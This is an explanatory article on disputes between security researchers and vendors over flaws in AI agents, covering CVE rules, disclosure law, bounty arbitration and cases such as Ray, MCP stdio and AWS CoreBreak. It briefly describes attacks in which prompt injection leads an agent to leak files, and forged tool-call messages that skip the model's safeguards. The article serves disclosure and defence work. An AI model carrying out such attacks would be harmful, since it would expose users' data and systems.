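Disclosure deadlines are based on the assumption that a product stays the same until the vendor patches it, but a hosted agent may change several times in 90 days without announcement. The researcher should therefore repeat the test just before publishing and state the last date on which the attack succeeded. If the attack no longer works, the researcher can still publish, but should describe it as a past flaw and not claim that the vendor secretly fixed it.

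One technique may also work against many vendors' products. The attack that Guan's team used on GitHub affected three companies' agents. One vendor may confirm such a flaw while another denies it, and when the first publishes its fix, attackers can try the same technique on the second vendor's customers. The researcher should tell every vendor that others have the report, propose the same publication date to all of them and test each product separately, since one vendor's confirmation is weak evidence about another's product.

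CERT/CC advises considering a shorter embargo when many vendors are involved, because each additional vendor makes a leak more likely. If each vendor independently has a 5% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with three vendors and 64% with twenty. Maintainers of agent frameworks often don't know which companies have built products on their code, so publication may be the only way to reach them.

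An AI company's terms of service may also forbid users from bypassing its safeguards, which is more or less what a prompt injection test does. CERT/CC tells vendors to handle a possible breach of the rules separately from the flaw. If the flaw is real, the vendor should fix it and publish as normal, regardless of how the researcher found it.

### Legal protection and reporting duties

Many disclosure programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A guide led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA urges suppliers to let researchers report flaws "without fear of undue legal action or retaliation". The guide is only advice, so protection still depends on what each company has promised. When Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, they also called for AI companies to offer safe harbours more widely.

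A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, but testing an agent often involves other companies' services. Brave's demonstration involved Reddit and Gmail, and Perplexity couldn't have given permission on behalf of either. A safe harbour may also cover only some kinds of testing, or require the researcher to keep the flaw secret until the vendor agrees to publication. A vendor that denies the flaw may never agree. VulnCheck refuses to take part in programmes that prohibit publication. A researcher should read the terms before testing, since it may be too late to refuse them afterwards.

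Government policy gives some further protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries.

In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 imposes duties on manufacturers but sets no rules on when researchers may publish. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. It must also report severe security incidents and inform affected users. Under the Act, these duties start on 11 September 2026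 and cover products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, apply from 11 December 2027.

The law covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, along with remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. It would normally cover an installed browser such as Comet, including the servers its assistant depends on. It does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and may not cover a chatbot available only through a website.

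A disputed report doesn't trigger the 24-hour duty by itself. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on a test account isn't enough. But if real attacks follow, a manufacturer that dismissed a detailed report will find it harder to claim that it didn't understand what was happening. Under Article 15, anyone may report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA, so a researcher can do this after the vendor rejects the report and before deciding whether to publish.

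## Who decides when the two sides still disagree?

No single body rules on whether a disputed flaw in an AI agent is real. Several organisations can each settle part of the disagreement, but they usually decide from what both sides send them, without repeating the attack.

The two sides may disagree about whether the reported behaviour is a flaw, how severe it is, or what the bounty programme owes, and answering one question doesn't settle the others. For example, the vendors in the GitHub Actions case paid bounties without publishing CVE records. x402warden's complaint about Coinbase concerned how severe the flaw was, not whether it was real.

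| Question | Who can answer it | What the vendor must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a flaw? | The CVE Program, by publishing a record | Nothing, though the public record may contradict it |
| How serious is it? | The vendor, a vulnerability database or anyone else who publishes a score | Nothing |
| What does the researcher earn? | The vendor, or an arbitrator if both sides agreed to one | Pay, if an arbitrator orders it |

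### Who may assign a CVE record

A CVE record is the closest thing to a public ruling that a flaw exists. The CVE Program, which the US government sponsors, leaves most decisions to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that may assign CVE numbers. There were 469 CNAs in August 2025, according to the program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2025). Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products, so the company that denies a flaw may also decide whether it gets a number.

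The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, let such a vendor decide first, but its decision is not final. If the flaw is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or does not respond, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root decides it does, it must tell another CNA to assign a CVE number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.

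If a reported flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it exists, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure, which has no 72-hour limit. The researcher may therefore get a faster decision by publishing first, an unfortunate incentive when users have no protection yet.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability to assign a CVE ID, but that evidence doesn't have to include a successful reproduction. If the CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the ID. It can't refuse only because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud, and it shouldn't wait for a fix.

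The rules treat most insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user makes. It would therefore be harder to get a vulnerability number for SquareX's demonstration, which needed developer mode, than for an attack on a fresh installation. Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method doesn't usually count as a vulnerability either, so a researcher who gets malicious text past a prompt injection filter should also show what the agent did next, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

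The August rules also take away a vendor's right to decide first if reporters cannot request a CVE number from it without accepting secrecy terms that would block publication of the record.

MITRE, the US non-profit that administers the programme, also acts as a CNA of last resort. MITRE (2026) says it can assign a CVE number over a vendor's objection after a valid dispute, but the request joins the same queue as all others. MITRE checks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical" and does not coordinate disclosure between the two sides. Vendors sometimes lose these disputes. In one case described in CVE Board minutes, another CNA, acting for a researcher, challenged a vendor's handling of a report and eventually published the record itself.

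A CVE record doesn't oblige the vendor to fix the flaw or even to admit that it exists. The CVE Board may revoke a vendor's status as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for serious or repeated rule violations, but the vendor would lose only its authority to assign CVE IDs.

### An appeal against curl

The curl project, which is its own CNA, won such a dispute in June 2026. The daniel.haxx.se post *a CVE dispute* gives the project's side. In December 2025, curl had fixed a bug in how it checks whether a website's security certificate matches the site's name. The bug mattered only for names beginning with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. The developers thought an attack was too unlikely to deserve a CVE number, and the reporter appealed to MITRE.

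MITRE contacted curl on 10 February, 28 May and 15 June. Each time, curl gave much the same reasons and linked to the same public discussion. MITRE ruled for curl on 24 June, 134 days after its first message. The 72-hour deadline for public flaws was probably already in force, because the revision history of the August rules lists no change to it.

MITRE said it had reviewed the material from both sides but did not mention running a test. A test was hardly necessary, since curl had already admitted and fixed the bug. The two sides disagreed about how likely an attack was, but MITRE ruled that the bug was not a vulnerability. MITRE says disputes like this are common when a CNA assigns CVE IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. The vendor of an AI agent could make the same argument about a prompt injection that works one time in fifty.

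The curl post also estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, and points out that each CVE record therefore takes up the time of security teams around the world, who run checks and updates. That is a good reason not to assign CVE records to trivial bugs in installed software, but a weaker one for a hosted agent, because the vendor can update it for everyone at once.

### What the "disputed" label means

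Either side can also challenge a record after publication. Under the policy the CVE Program (2022) adopted that September, one ground for a challenge was that the record lacked the information needed to re-create the flaw, so a vendor that couldn't reproduce an attack could contest the record. The CNA had three business days to acknowledge the challenge and normally five more to decide. The losing side could appeal to a Root and, in rare cases, to a council of all the Roots. The programme replaced this policy in July 2025, after people complained that the process was a "black box".

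If the disagreement continues, the CVE record can carry a "disputed" tag, and the current rules require an explanation with the tag. The tag means only that the parties disagree; the flaw may still be real. According to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*, the tag can be temporary or stay indefinitely. Withdrawing the record is a separate step, called rejection.

Most disputed CVE records are not rejected. For runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted the records with 2025 numbers in early January 2026. Of about 40,000 records, only 120 carried the "disputed" tag and another 18 had been rejected after a dispute, which means 13% of the 138 disputed records were rejected. The share for 2024 was much higher, at 82 of 187 (44%), and Beardsley treats that year as the outlier. He suggests that disputes are rare either because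 most records are sound or because the process is too much trouble.

The programme has some reason to prefer the tag to a final decision. In an earlier curl case, according to daniel.haxx.se, MITRE thought a disputed record would confuse the public less than a rejected one, because the reporter would probably appeal against a rejection. But the tag leaves readers to judge the flaw for themselves. CVE Board minutes show that members have discussed this problem without resolving it. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions, while others preferred to keep showing both views.

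### The Ray framework

Ray is Anyscale's open-source framework for spreading AI work across many computers. In November 2023 Anyscale disclosed five flaws in it and fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, lets anyone who can reach Ray's job interface run code on the machine. TechTarget reports that Anyscale called this a feature and saw no need for a fix.

The CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2023-48022*, tags the flaw as disputed, and the change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the tag to 21 March 2024. *CVE-2023-48022* from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reproduces Anyscale's objection that the documentation tells people not to use Ray outside a strictly controlled network. Outside bodies still rated the flaw, and INCIBE lists it at 9.8 out of 10.

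Attackers later used the flaw on servers that their owners had left open to the internet, as Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. Both statements could be true, since victims may not have noticed the attacks or may not have told Anyscale.

The "disputed" label may have made the flaw harder to notice. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* notes that a search for vulnerable computers on the internet found millions of possible problems but didn't include disputed flaws such as this one. A security team that relied on such a search could have missed a flaw that attackers were already using.

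Anyscale has since added a login check, but it is off by default and available only in version 2.52.0 and later. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the flaw as disputed after an update in August 2026. A later entry in a vendor's database, Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022*, says attackers have used the flaw to build a self-spreading botnet and that more than 230,000 Ray servers are exposed. Those servers have not necessarily been compromised, and the entry is weaker evidence than Oligo's own research.

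The attacks prove the danger was real but don't show who was responsible for it. Anyscale can say the victims ignored its instructions. The current CVE rules partly support each side, because a default setting that allows direct exploitation should count as a vulnerability, but a consistently documented and widely known default may not. Thousands of servers were compromised, so it is hard to argue that users widely understood the warning, and the researchers seem to have the better case.

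### Appeals, mediation and arbitration over bounties

A researcher who disagrees with a bounty decision should usually start by replying to the vendor with new evidence. GitHub reopened Guan's report after he did this. If the vendor doesn't change its decision, researchers on the large bounty platforms can ask platform staff to review the case or mediate.

A mediator reads the correspondence, asks each side to explain its position and looks for mistakes, such as a triager testing the wrong version. This can help a lot when the vendor has misunderstood the report. But a mediator normally can't force the vendor to acknowledge a flaw or pay for the report. The vendor is also the platform's customer, so a researcher may reasonably doubt that the platform is neutral.

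The best evidence in a payment dispute is often the programme's own rules. If they list a set sum for stealing another user's data, the researcher should match each step of the attack to that wording. Vendors change their rules, so the researcher should save a dated copy before testing.

Some cryptocurrency bug bounties offer arbitration, in which both sides agree beforehand to accept an outsider's decision. Immunefi, a bug bounty platform for blockchain projects, offers it to programmes that opt in. Unlike a mediator, an arbitrator can order the project to pay, and courts in most countries will enforce the award.

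Suppose a programme promises $50,000 for a critical flaw and $5,000 for a medium one, and the project accepts a report but rates the flaw medium. The arbitrator can compare the demonstrated harm with the programme's definition of "critical" and award the researcher the other $45,000 if the harm meets it. If the flaw is in a smart contract, running the attack on a local fork may be enough to show the harm. A flaw in an AI agent is harder for an arbitrator's expert to check without the vendor's cooperation.

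Arbitration also costs money, so it makes little sense for a $500 bounty. To settle the payment, the arbitrator may have to decide whether the flaw is real, but that decision binds only the two parties and often stays private. It doesn't create a CVE record or warn other users.

### What coordinators can do

A coordinator such as CERT/CC is most useful when the two sides have stopped communicating. It can contact the vendor through its own channels, bring in other affected companies and publish a note with the vendor's statement next to the researcher's claim. CERT/CC is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). It can't order the vendor to run a test, open its logs or fix the product, but its publication deadline gives the vendor a reason to answer.

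National agencies do similar work. CISA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which urges vendors not to threaten researchers, jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires each member state to name a response team that can act as an intermediary and help negotiate a publication date.

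Some coordinators also have a formal role in CVE disputes. Japan's JPCERT/CC and Spain's INCIBE are Roots, so they can review decisions by the CNAs they supervise. Google is also a Root, so the reviewer can be a company with products of its own.

### AWS and the CoreBreak flaws

A vendor can accept that one product has a flaw while treating similar behaviour in another as the customer's responsibility. The Hacker News (2026) reports an example from Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of several companies affected by a group of flaws called CoreBreak. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, presented the flaws at the Black Hat conference in August.

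In AWS's managed agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, a logged-in user could send a message that looked like the model's own request to use a tool. The software then ran the tool without calling the model, so safeguards in the system prompt had no effect. AWS assigned CVE-2026-18830 to the flaw, with a severity of 8.6, and blocked these messages on its own servers by 31 July, so customers didn't have to do anything.

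Ingber and Ivgi say AgentCore uses Strands, an open-source AWS library that other developers can build into their own agents. In June the project closed a proposal to remove the Strands code that skips the model, and the code was still there on 5 August. AWS told the researchers that this behaviour was the customer's responsibility under its division of responsibilities. It changed the documentation instead, telling developers not to build an agent's message history from input that outsiders can influence.

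AWS's argument is reasonable, because an application that accepts only plain text from its users may never be exposed, and a library can't detect which messages the developer has already checked. But if AgentCore does run on Strands, AWS's own developers made the mistake that the documentation now warns about. Other developers will probably make it too, which is a good reason to make the library safer by default.

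The CVE rules don't clearly settle the matter. When products share vulnerable code, one CVE number should cover all of them, so Strands would belong on AWS's record if the flaw is the code that skips the model, but not if it is the missing check in the managed service. AWS classified the flaw as a failure to validate input, which fits the second reading. A researcher who disagrees could dispute the record.

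Outsiders can read the Strands code and the closed proposal, but they can't inspect AgentCore in the same way. The public advisories don't mention whether anyone exploited the flaw before AWS fixed it.

A flaw can be fixed without getting a CVE number. In response to CoreBreak, Google fixed two related flaws in its agent toolkit but gave only one a number. The researchers said the other didn't get one because it affected an optional mode. Published records can also be wrong. The description in the record for a CoreBreak flaw in a Vercel product names the wrong software package.

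### Is the Model Context Protocol itself at fault?

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind Comet's disputed interface. *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion column in The Register, describes a dispute over the protocol's design. Researchers said a flaw in the protocol could let attackers take full control of up to 200,000 servers. They asked Anthropic more than once for a fix, but the company kept answering that the protocol worked as intended.

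The dispute is about stdio, a mode in which an application starts an MCP server as a program on the same computer. An outsider who can influence which program starts can run commands on that computer.

The researchers argue that a single change by Anthropic could have reduced the risk in software packages with more than 150 million downloads. Without it, every developer has to discover and prevent the same mistake. They point to at least ten high or critical CVEs in separate tools and agents that use the protocol.

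The column quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "an explicit part of how MCP stdio servers work". The best argument for this position is that the mode is meant to start programs, so the error lies with a developer who lets strangers choose which one. But in the same quotation, Anthropic says the design "does not represent a secure default". If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic conceded a good part of the researchers' case.

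When several products are vulnerable because they use the same specification, the CVE rules require a single number if there is no secure way to use it, and a separate number for each vulnerable product if there is. The ten separate CVEs therefore fit Anthropic's position, but they don't prove it right, because CNAs should also assign separate numbers when they aren't sure.

Ten serious cases suggest that developers easily make this mistake, which supports a safer default even if the protocol itself doesn't meet the definition of a vulnerability. The other figures are less informative because the 200,000 figure counts servers at risk rather than servers attacked, and one user can download a package many times.

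### Who wrote the Snowflake flaw?

Sometimes only the vendor has the records needed to check a disputed fact. When Wiz said in September 2026 that GitHub's Copilot Autofix had written a flaw in Snowflake's code, outsiders could disprove only part of the claim.

According to The Next Web, the error arose because GitHub can combine all the changes in a pull request into one entry, and the combined entry listed Copilot as a co-author. The reporter Swati Khandelwal looked at the separate changes and found that Copilot's had affected a different file. GitHub's history attributed the unsafe change to a named Snowflake engineer. Anyone could repeat this check because the project's history was public.

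After an internal review, GitHub rejected Wiz's claim. It said a person had written the contributions that led to the flaw, and that Copilot Autofix had neither contributed to nor reviewed them. Wiz changed its post the same evening to say it was "unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted". The Register, which had reported the original claim, changed its headline and published a correction. It added that it "won't be trusting Wiz for a very long time".

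Wiz's revised post still said that Copilot had checked the finished pull request and missed the flaw, which contradicts GitHub's account. The public history shows which account submitted each change, but it doesn't show every check that ran or whether the engineer used an AI tool privately. GitHub's logs should show whether Autofix reviewed the code, but GitHub hasn't published them. Each company has a commercial interest in the answer, because Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub.

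Snowflake said it had found no unauthorised access, and every unusual query in its audit logs reportedly matched Wiz's testing. Those logs are also private, so outsiders have to trust the two companies about how far the access went.

The flaw has no CVE record, and the CVE Program doesn't decide who or what wrote a line of code. GitHub could answer that question by letting an independent investigator see the logs for that one pull request.
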